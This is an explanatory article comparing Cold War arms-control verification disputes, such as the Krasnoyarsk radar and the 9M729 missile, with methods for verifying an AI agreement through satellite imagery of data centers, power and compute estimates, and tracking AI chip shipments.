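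The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, took the matter to the SCC that year. He told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar violated the treaty and asked him to halt construction while they discussed it. Starodubov called the charge "groundless", according to a secret American report quoted at length in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985). He said the radar would track objects in space and help verify agreements there. An agreed statement attached to the treaty exempted large radars built for those purposes.

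Ellis checked the answer against what American intelligence had learned about the radar's position and direction, and replied that the radar could not follow Soviet spacecraft as they entered orbit or landed. It closely resembled radars that the Soviets themselves had identified as early-warning stations, and it filled an obvious gap in their coverage. The Americans were less sure of its purpose. Some officials expected it to direct interceptors in a future missile defense, while Ellis also stressed its value for ordinary early warning. The legal case did not depend on which view was right, because neither kind of radar was allowed at that location.

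Soviet officials privately reached the same conclusion. Katayev (1986), who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note in December 1986, three years after the exchange in Geneva, that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inward. He described it as covering missile threats from the northeast, which supports the explanation that it was meant for early warning.

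The admission stayed private, and in November 1987 six senior officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, advised the leadership to bargain. They proposed to mothball the radar if the United States did the same with its new radars in Greenland and Britain, which they considered illegal too. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment in return for an American promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years. Their memo, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), does not admit a violation, and the officials themselves put the word "violations" in quotation marks in the title.

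President Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether to call the radar a "material breach", a legal term for a violation serious enough to entitle the other side to suspend a treaty. The options paper attached to a July 1988 memo by Powell, in *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, sets out the debate. Officials broadly agreed that the rule on radars was essential to the treaty, but no agency had proposed suspending any part of it, and some feared that a declaration without action would look weak. Under both options in the paper, the United States would have told the Soviets that there would be no new strategic arms treaty until they resolved the violation. Reagan never made the declaration. In a diary entry of 18 January 1989, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he wrote that there was no time left to make the change.

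The Soviet position softened in stages. Construction stopped in October 1987. In July 1988, Moscow offered to dismantle the radar but still insisted it was for tracking space objects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. A formal review of the treaty in August ended without agreement. Soviet negotiators also suggested turning the site into a space center, so the two sides had to work out how much of it could remain. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, Nitze and Timbie advised Secretary of State George Shultz to insist on removing both antennas and the buildings that held them. The power supply and other support buildings might stay if the Soviets could not rebuild the radar faster than the 1972 negotiators had envisaged.

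Shevardnadze finally told the Soviet parliament on 23 October 1989 that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) also quotes him as saying that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth, and he implied that the military had misled it. That may explain the first years of denial, but it is less convincing for the later ones, given Katayev's note and the memo Shevardnadze himself had signed. He gave a more practical motive in the same speech, saying that dismantling the radar would open the way to the strategic arms agreement.

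### Did the SCC excuse violations?

Long before Krasnoyarsk, critics had accused the commission of explaining away Soviet cheating. Melvin Laird, who had defended the 1972 agreements before Congress as defense secretary, wrote in *Reader's Digest* that the Soviet Union had repeatedly and flagrantly violated them. The Heritage Foundation pointed to reports of 64 Soviet missile submarines at sea when the limit was 62. The Carter administration answered that the extra boats did not count because they had not yet begun sea trials, but the critics considered this answer the usual legalism.

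Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary under Reagan, made the most specific charge, that the Carter administration had settled its concerns "by accepting what has been done in violation of the treaties". Paul Nitze, the chief arms adviser, supported him. Perle considered the SCC a technical forum for ambiguities and thought the real problem was violations.

Graybeal replied that he knew of no Soviet violation of the 1972 agreements themselves and that Laird had exaggerated. Buchheim wrote that in every case the Soviets had stopped the questioned practice or later information had allayed American concerns, and that none of the practices had affected the strategic balance. He said the Soviets would tolerate even the word "cheating" in private but did not take it well in public.

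The eight American questions support Buchheim's claim only in part. In four cases Soviet behavior improved after the Americans noticed a problem: the SA-5 tracking stopped, a broader increase in concealment leveled off in early 1975, and the Soviets dismantled the overdue launchers and removed the net. The extra silos turned out not to be a violation. Another question was about surplus launchers at a missile-defense test range. The Soviets had disabled these launchers but had not dismantled them exactly as declared. The launchers had no military importance, so the United States raised the question to insist on accurate declarations.

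The SS-19 and the Kamchatka radar fit Perle's description better. The United States accepted both, and rewrote the definition of a light missile to include the SS-19. If Perle meant to count the SS-19 as a violation, he was wrong, because the Soviets had never agreed to the rule it supposedly broke. But Buchheim's summary doesn't fit either. Deployment of the SS-19 continued, and more information about its size would not have reassured anyone.

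Krasnoyarsk damaged the commissioners' case more. The Soviet Union began building a radar there, in a forbidden location, around 1979, when the SCC's defenders could point to a good record and Graybeal was defending secrecy as a deterrent to cheating. Yet the Reagan administration, which publicly accused Moscow of violations, had no quicker remedy. By early 1985 it had made fourteen charges and, according to the Los Angeles Times, had done nothing about them. Kenneth Adelman, the director of its arms control agency, agreed with Buchheim on one point, that American security had not yet suffered.

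### The 9M729 and the limits of secret evidence

The Reagan administration wanted inspectors as well as satellites, and it won the right to inspect in the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. That right expired on 31 May 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. After that, the parties again relied on their own equipment.

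In 2013 the United States privately told Russia that it suspected a banned cruise missile, and in July 2014 it announced a violation. The announcement gave no details of the missile and cited no evidence, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2016) noted. Russia denied the charge and countered that the Mk-41 launchers the United States was installing on land for missile defense broke the same treaty.

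More than three years later, on 29 November 2017, Christopher Ford became the first American official to publicly identify the missile as the 9M729, in a speech reported in CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* gave the main public account of the evidence a year later. Russia had first tested the missile well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher. The treaty allowed such tests for missiles meant for ships or submarines. Russia then fired the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher on land. Neither series of tests looked illegal alone, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

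The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggested that this was partly why the Obama administration had not published conclusive proof. The United States had to show that both series involved the same missile, which a photograph of a launcher or a record of one flight could not do. Showing this in public would probably have exposed how the United States knew.

Russian complaints that Washington would not share its evidence are only partly convincing. The United States said it had given Moscow the Russian designation of the launcher vehicle, the names of the companies that made the missile and launcher, and the coordinates of the tests. The October 2018 edition of the Congressional Research Service study quotes the list. The Russian government could have identified the missile from those details, if it had any doubt. The secrecy was a bigger problem for other governments and the public, who for years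 had to choose between an American assertion and a Russian denial.

The treaty's Special Verification Commission met to discuss the dispute in November 2016 and again in December 2017. The first meeting made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Russia went on to deploy several battalions with the missile. When the United States suspended its obligations in February 2019, the White House said there had been nearly six years of diplomacy and more than thirty meetings. The American withdrawal took effect that August.

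### What a settlement needed besides evidence

Outside observation gave a government grounds to raise a question without the other side's permission. It also helped that government test the answer, as with the extra silos and the claim that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for space tracking, and showed whether the disputed activity later stopped. Without it, the SCC would have had little to discuss except what each side chose to declare. But the record contains only disputes that somebody noticed, so it can't show how much observation missed. The late discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar is a reason not to assume that it missed little.

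The parties also needed a rule that both had accepted, preferably one about something visible. The SS-19 dispute had no such rule. At Krasnoyarsk the rule was clear and the radar's location and direction made the American case very strong, but the dispute still took six years to settle. The Soviet Union had spent a great deal on the radar and would have been embarrassed to give it up, whereas removing a net had involved little expense or embarrassment.

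To settle a dispute, both governments also had to want something that it put at risk. In the late 1970s that was SALT II, and the negotiators used its text to solve three problems that the SCC had not closed, which were the SS-19, the Minuteman shelters and the abandoned American launchers that the Soviets had complained about. In 1989 the Soviet leadership wanted the strategic arms treaty that the United States was withholding. In the 9M729 dispute each government accused the other of breaking the INF Treaty, and neither wanted to preserve it enough to accept the other's terms.

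## What can satellites and power data show about a data center?

Like a missile silo, a large data center takes many months to build in the open, so satellites can follow the work from the start. Only governments had such pictures in the 1970s, but companies now sell them to anyone, and researchers use them to estimate how much electricity a site's computers can draw. One research organization had covered 86 sites by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. However, an AI agreement would probably limit chips or compute rather than electricity, and estimating either from electricity requires several assumptions that can't be drawn from photographs.

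### What an analyst can see

The resolution of a satellite image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 meters, enough to show cleared land, new roads and large roofs. To identify a data center's equipment, an analyst needs 50 centimeters or better, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a May 2026 report by a trained imagery analyst. The small fans on some cooling units are clear only at about 30 centimeters or less. A recent image that sharp can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

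The halls that hold the chips are usually the largest buildings on the site and have flat, pale roofs. Warehouses look much the same from above, so analysts study what stands around the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation.

In the United States, a substation is usually an open gray lot with transformers, steel frames and metal bars that carry the current. In the United Arab Emirates or China, it may be inside a building. Backup generators are usually diesel engines in narrow boxes, in rows beside the hall. Gas turbines that provide a site's main power are larger and have cylindrical exhaust stacks, which look like circles from above. Some sites have no turbines because their electricity comes from power plants elsewhere.

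The cooling equipment is the most useful of these features, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. Cooling towers, which do this by evaporating water, stand in rectangular clusters and have large round fans on top. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with a grid of smaller fans. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, but they typically need cooling towers outside.

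Some details are visible only during construction. An analyst who sees a hall's foundations may be able to estimate how many rows of server racks it will hold. The arrival of cooling equipment and a substation is a sign that the site will open soon, because builders add them after the frame, roof and walls. Few large features change after a site opens, so the federation considers ordinary photographs better for tracking construction than operation.

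### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Epoch AI estimates a site's electrical capacity from its cooling equipment. It collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products and worked out how cooling capacity depends on things a satellite can see: the number of fans on a unit, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. Chillers and cooling towers have separate models. The analyst identifies the type of unit, counts the units and then makes two calculations:

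IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Site power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that the servers and network equipment can draw. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting, that the cooling equipment must also remove. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the maximum power of the whole site divided by the maximum IT power. Epoch normally uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which build very efficient sites, and 1.4 for others.

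Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a good test of the model. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these figures, the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. According to a permit document for the building, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which is about 212 megawatts by standard industry conversions.

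Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. A satellite can show a fan's diameter but not its speed. In practice the errors have been smaller. In the two cases where Epoch obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. Where it had some other figure to compare with, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model gave between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so these comparisons probably make the model look more accurate than it is. A further analysis by Epoch suggests that four in five estimates of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

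Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much power. Amazon's standard buildings cause a different problem because they can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips with no obvious fans outside. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

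To catch such mistakes, Epoch compares several kinds of evidence. Its six estimates for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147. Some of the estimates came from company statements. An American researcher can freely use such statements and local permits. A government checking on a rival could still count the fans itself, but it might not trust documents written by the rival's companies and officials.

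### Is the site running?

Cooling equipment indicates how much power a site could use, which may be well above what it does use. For example, a new hall may have all its fans in place but be half empty. To calculate electricity use, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) distinguishes capacity, the largest load that the site's electrical equipment can deliver, from utilization, the average share of that capacity that the site draws over a year.

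Thermal cameras, which record heat, can help show activity at a data center. The company SatVu sells thermal satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 meters and launched its second satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), a marketing page for investors, claims that the company's images can reveal when a site starts up, which parts of it are active and whether its opening has been delayed. It gives the example of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, where it says the image shows which units in the electrical yard were carrying a load. Such images are useful, but a hall full of AI chips could look much the same as a bitcoin mine. SatVu also advertises monitoring "regardless of weather", although thick cloud blocks infrared light as well as visible light.

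Few independent tests of the method on data centers seem to exist, and the federation still listed the method as a subject for future research in May 2026. It is also hard to estimate a data center's power use from its roof temperature, because wind, weather and the design of the cooling system all affect that temperature. The type of sensor also matters. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that HotSat-2 lacks the pair of infrared channels that other satellites use to correct for water vapor. Without them, it can't measure the absolute temperature of the sea surface, which an analyst would want for a site that releases its heat into the sea.

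Temperature readings taken over a full day may be more informative than a single reading. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that a working data center may stay within a narrow range of temperatures day and night because its chips run constantly.

Electricity records can also help distinguish a data center from an office building, because a data center's demand is high and nearly flat, while an office building uses much less power at night. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, notes that smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have flat demand too. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, and the largest can draw up to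 500 megawatts.

Meter readings are more useful when the owner has already declared what is inside. An inspector could calculate how much power the declared chips should use and compare this with the actual draw, and an excess might mean undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart call this power accounting and warn that it is difficult at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds. It also requires readings from the utility, which a foreign government would normally need the host state's help to get. That government could photograph the power lines and substations without anyone's permission. In the language of the 1970s agreements, the photographs would count as national technical means, while getting the readings would be a cooperative measure.

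### Ajman and the meaning of "complete"

In October 2024 Khazna, a company that builds data centers in the Middle East, announced a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. The federation compared the company's statements with free satellite images from May 2024 to November 2025.

Khazna accurately announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025 the company announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and large stretches of bare ground at the eastern end. That image predates the announcement by eighteen days, but images from 28 May and 10 June still show the base of the building, with what are probably concrete slabs over a black layer. The metal frame was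 not close to complete until late August, when part of the eastern end was still exposed.

Khazna's schedule was also too optimistic. It first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In the April announcement, it gave December 2026 for the initial phase, which fits the images and the 18 to 30 months that such projects usually take.

The federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Similarly, it was unclear in 1976 what counted as finished for the overdue Soviet launchers. If an AI agreement required states to report construction, it would have to define the stages, preferably by something visible from above, such as a closed roof or the first working cooling tower.

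### Colossus and its turbines

Colossus, a data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, holds about 200,000 AI chips. Photographs taken from an airplane on 31 March 2025 for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, showed 35 gas turbines at the site. xAI began removing some after public complaints, and a satellite image from 19 October shows 12.

The federation calls the 35 turbines a clear violation. It says xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and received approval for 15 permanent ones by July 2025. The 2024 offer is doubtful, because the county health department appears to have issued its first permit for the turbines only in July 2025, and the earlier argument was about whether temporary turbines needed a permit at all. The flight showed how many turbines there were, but whether they were illegal depended on the rules and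 local paperwork.

The flight over Memphis was also easy to arrange because the United States allows such flights. A rival government would need permission to send an airplane over the site, and Moscow refused such permission in 1955. But the turbines are large enough to count in a good satellite image, as the October picture shows.

The substations gave a rough idea of the site's power. In July 2024 the local utility published a satellite image with labels on two of them, one of 8 megawatts and a planned one of 150. Later images show a third substation about as large as the planned one, so the federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. The utility supported this inference in May 2025, when it said xAI was receiving 150 megawatts through the first two substations and had asked for another 150 through a new one. The inference depended on the utility having labeled a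 substation of about the same size.

Epoch's cooling method, which didn't need the labels, gave a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts. The range includes the published figure of 300 megawatts, but its upper end is two and a half times its lower end.

### From power to training compute

A range that wide matters if an agreement limits training. Suppose an analyst knows only that a site can draw between 200 and 500 megawatts and wants to know what its owner could train there. The calculation has two steps:

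Chips = site power ÷ overhead factor ÷ power per installed chip

Training compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

The overhead factor covers everything on the site except IT equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives 1.3 as typical. This example uses Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 and assumes that the chip alone uses 1,200 watts. Epoch multiplies chip power by 1.74, a factor it takes from the specifications of a Blackwell server, to include the rest of the server and the network equipment. That makes about 2,100 watts per installed chip.

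Researchers often express a chip's speed in H100-equivalents, multiples of the peak speed of Nvidia's older H100. Epoch measures that speed in an 8-bit number format that it believes most leading training runs use, and gets about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, rate the B200 at about 2.5 H100-equivalents, or 5 × 10^15. No training run keeps every chip busy at full speed, and the example assumes that the developer achieves 30 percent of the peak. The run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. For a site of 300 megawatts:

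300,000,000 watts ÷ 1.3 ÷ 2,100 watts ≈ 110,000 chips

110,000 × 5 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

| Site power | Chips | Compute in 90 days | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 73,000 | 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 106 days |
| 300 MW | 110,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 70 days |
| 500 MW | 183,000 | 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 42 days |

Whether the spread in power estimates matters depends on the compute limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals for international agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute, with limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At 300 megawatts, the site in the example would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 17 hours, so checking a limit that low doesn't require a precise power estimate. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the site would be just under the limit after 90 days at 200 megawatts, but over it at the other two power estimates.

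The other assumptions widen the range further. If the site drew 200 megawatts, held only H100s and achieved 20 percent of their peak speed, 90 days of training would total about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP. (This uses Scher and Thiergart's figure of 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s.) If it drew 500 megawatts, held B200s and achieved 40 percent of their peak speed, the total would be about 2.9 × 10^27, nearly eight times as much.

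The formula's estimate of the number of chips can be far off. For Colossus, it gives 110,000 chips for 300 megawatts, but the site holds about 200,000 because many are older models that use less power each. The error in compute is smaller because the older chips are also slower. If all 200,000 were H100s, the formula would overestimate the site's peak speed by a little more than a third.

These figures are upper limits on what the site could train under the stated assumptions, because the chips may spend much of the 90 days on inference.

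### Huawei's site at Horinger

Colossus is in an open country whose utilities readily share information, so Epoch's study of a Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a better guide to what one state might learn about another. Huawei is China's largest developer of AI chips, and the site is one of the largest AI data centers in China. Cottier and Bye published a condensed version of the study on 12 November 2026.

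The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the North zone have few or no rooftop cooling towers, while those in the West and South zones have many. Modern AI servers can use more than ten times as much power as ordinary ones in the same space, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips and excluded it. The remaining four buildings had an estimated IT power capacity of 286 megawatts.

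They then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image shows what appears to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, some of the fans have colored "ghosts", which suggests they were spinning. A satellite camera records different colors a moment apart, so a moving fan blade appears in a slightly different place in each color.

Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, applies these clues to each building. In March 2026 one building in the South zone had new cooling towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch did not count it as fully operational. By 12 May the fans were moving and cars were parked outside, and Epoch changed its judgment. By August three of the four buildings were running. For the fourth, Epoch relied on a local government notice that the building had completed an official filing around 23 September. Epoch allowed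 three more months for installing servers and estimated that it would open in late December.

The estimate of computing power depends more heavily on Chinese sources. Only about 76 percent of the racks in the wider Horinger development zone were reported to be occupied, and Epoch reduced its figures to match. This appears to be why the database lists an expected 216 megawatts for the four buildings instead of 286. It lists 170 megawatts as in use so far. Epoch inferred which chips were installed from its estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into use four months after sale. It arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000.

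That was precise enough for Cottier and Bye, who were asking how far China's sites lag behind the American ones. The largest AI data center in the world is Colossus 2, a newer site in Tennessee that xAI started and SpaceX now owns. It has about 14 times the computing power of Horinger, so even the top of the range would leave Horinger far behind. If an agreement limited each site to 100,000 H100-equivalents, the same study could not show whether Huawei was complying.

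Much of that uncertainty is about the chips. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt of IT power. Google's Omaha site, which has more efficient chips, gets about 840, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. Epoch expects Omaha's IT power to grow by two-thirds by 2028, from 237 to 395 megawatts, and its computing power to more than quadruple as newer chips arrive. An analyst who watched only the cooling towers would miss most of the increase in computing power.

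### Heim and Pilz's doubts

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who had earlier studied the size of the data center industry, argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. Replying in its May 2026 report, the federation accepted that images can't show chips under a roof, but argued that they are still valuable for independently checking construction and visible equipment, and for broad estimates of capacity.

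The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Heim and Pilz were writing about computing power and the federation was writing mostly about buildings. The federation's Ajman case, for example, included no estimate of chips. The woman who wrote the federation's report had also worked on Epoch's database, so she was defending a method she had helped to apply.

The evidence since 2024 favors the federation on power. Estimates from the cooling method have usually been within a factor of two of the correct figure, and signs such as moving fans and vapor give some idea of whether a site is running. These signs don't measure how hard the computers are working, so Heim and Pilz are still right about consumption.

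Satellite images and power data still don't show which chips a data center uses. At Horinger, Epoch had to infer the type from sales. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an entry on another site, where Epoch judged that 110,000 Nvidia chips were operational because the turbines looked connected and Elon Musk had posted about the chips. A government that wanted to mislead could avoid such posts or write false ones.

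### Following a known site and finding an unknown one

In all of these cases the analysts knew roughly where to look. Epoch usually starts from a news story, a company announcement or a permit. For example, it learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. Its analysts searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. On another occasion, they were following a public lead to a Meta site in an Ohio business park when they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

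Searching a whole country without a lead is much harder. The federation doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centers this way, because the buildings may look too ordinary. It also considers automated searching mostly an idea for the future. Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about sites above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. They cite a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. In its test, the program identified every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts.

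Cooling explains why the program might fail at about that point. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt AI site can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only about 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a cluster of towers beside a small building stands out. A 1-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A 0.1-megawatt data center fits in a shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

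Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis. Recognizing a data center in a picture of one is also easier than finding one among all the buildings in a country. In a nationwide search, even a low rate of false alarms would produce a long list of factories and warehouses to check, and many of the actual data centers found would have nothing to do with AI. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide at 335 to 1,325, and the estimators thought it was probably too low.

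Similarly, American analysts in the Cold War counted silos at known missile bases with great care but were years late in finding the radar near Krasnoyarsk. If an AI agreement required each party to declare its large sites, the other parties would at least have coordinates for most of them and could follow those sites as Epoch followed Horinger. For undeclared sites, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that satellite and infrared images would help most when combined with inspections of suspicious buildings, which would need the other government's consent.

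## What can the movement of AI chips show?

A satellite can't show how many AI chips are in a building, but an analyst can start with the companies that make and sell the chips and count how many a country has acquired. If that is many more than its known data centers hold, the rest must be somewhere else. The count is only as accurate as the records behind it, which are much better for American-designed chips than for Chinese ones.

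### From chipmaking machines to servers

Production begins with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that can print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Factories called fabs use these and many other machines to turn wafers into processors. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the AI chips that American companies design, while Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, in Shanghai.

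An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory mounted beside the processor so that the processor can fetch data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, and Micron, in the United States, make nearly all of it. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in November 2026. Packaging plants join the processor and memory, and companies such as Dell and Super Micro build the finished chips into servers, often eight to a machine.

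After that, the chips become harder to follow. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a server may pass through a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. Most American-designed chips sold abroad are also made abroad, so American police have little chance to intercept them.

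### What an outsider can count

Company accounts give the best worldwide totals. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI chips and servers every quarter. Epoch AI divides that revenue among chip models, mostly using the company's comments on its earnings, then uses estimated prices to calculate how many chips Nvidia sold. Nvidia provided a check on this estimate when it disclosed that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025. But these figures don't show which country the chips ended up in.

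Customs records can help detect chip smuggling because the exporting and importing countries each keep their own. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers the gap consistent with smuggling. A smuggler has reason to mislabel servers leaving Malaysia, but the buyer has less reason to mislabel them on arrival, since China does not enforce American export law. Gaps can also have innocent causes, for example when goods travel through a third country and the two customs services record the route differently.

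A sudden rise in trade is even more ambiguous. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million the year before that. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* asked whether Malaysia was building AI data centers or passing chips on to China. It could have been doing both. Customs statistics also depend on shippers declaring their goods honestly. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had intercepted $12.2 million of AI servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

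Procurement notices are more specific but cover very little. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, often as part of much larger contracts. In trade data, it found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. These records show that smuggling happens and which routes it takes, but they are far too incomplete to show how much is smuggled in total.

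A government also has its own sources. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, has license applications, intelligence reports and tips from industry. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) describes a Reuters report that American authorities have also hidden location trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers. This tracking did not require the cooperation or knowledge of the servers' owners.

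### The chip balance

An analyst could combine all this information into a balance for one country:

Unlocated chips = made + imported − exported − retired − located

An analyst can compare a country's chip imports, including smuggled chips, with the chips located in data centers that the analyst has identified or the country has declared. Nuclear inspectors keep a similar balance for plutonium and enriched uranium and call the difference "material unaccounted for".

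The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that, after subtracting exports and retired chips, an analyst estimates that a country has 2.0 million chips, give or take 10 percent. The analyst has located 1.85 million of them, give or take 5 percent. That leaves 150,000 unlocated chips, three-quarters as many as Colossus holds. But the first figure could be off by 200,000 and the second by 92,500. If the two errors are independent, they combine like this:

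√(200,000² + 92,500²) ≈ 220,000

The error is larger than the balance, so there may be 370,000 unlocated chips or none, and the balance alone cannot prove either. The next table shows, for the same invented totals, how much the estimate would improve with better information.

| Error in chips acquired | Error in chips located | Combined error | Does a balance of 150,000 stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
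| ±10% | ±5% | 220,000 | No |
| ±10% | ±2.5% | 205,000 | No |
| ±5% | ±5% | 136,000 | Barely |
| ±2% | ±2% | 54,000 | Yes |

Counting the known data centers twice as accurately hardly helps if the estimate of chips acquired is still poor. Repeating the same estimate every quarter may not help either, because a wrong assumption about prices would affect every quarter equally. Production and shipping records from the chipmaker would reduce the error much more. Serial numbers would be better still, because the analyst could match individual chips against a list instead of subtracting one large estimate from another. Owners would also have to report the chips they scrapped and let others check those reports, much as the Soviet Union declared its dismantled launchers.

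A real gap could still have an innocent explanation. New chips may be at sea, in a warehouse or in a finished data hall that does not have electricity yet.

### Nvidia's count at Megaspeed

In late 2025 Nvidia attempted such a count for one customer, Megaspeed, at the US government's request. Megaspeed is based in Singapore and rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. It had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia found about 86,000 of them, leaving about 50,000 unlocated. American officials suspected that some had gone to China, but Megaspeed denied smuggling any.

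Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but it did not say how many it had found in the warehouses. It had told officials that it visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. More than a third of the chips were missing from the first count, and a year later outsiders still couldn't confirm the second. This should have been an easy balance to draw up, because it covered one company with well-documented purchases and the manufacturer did the counting.

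### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

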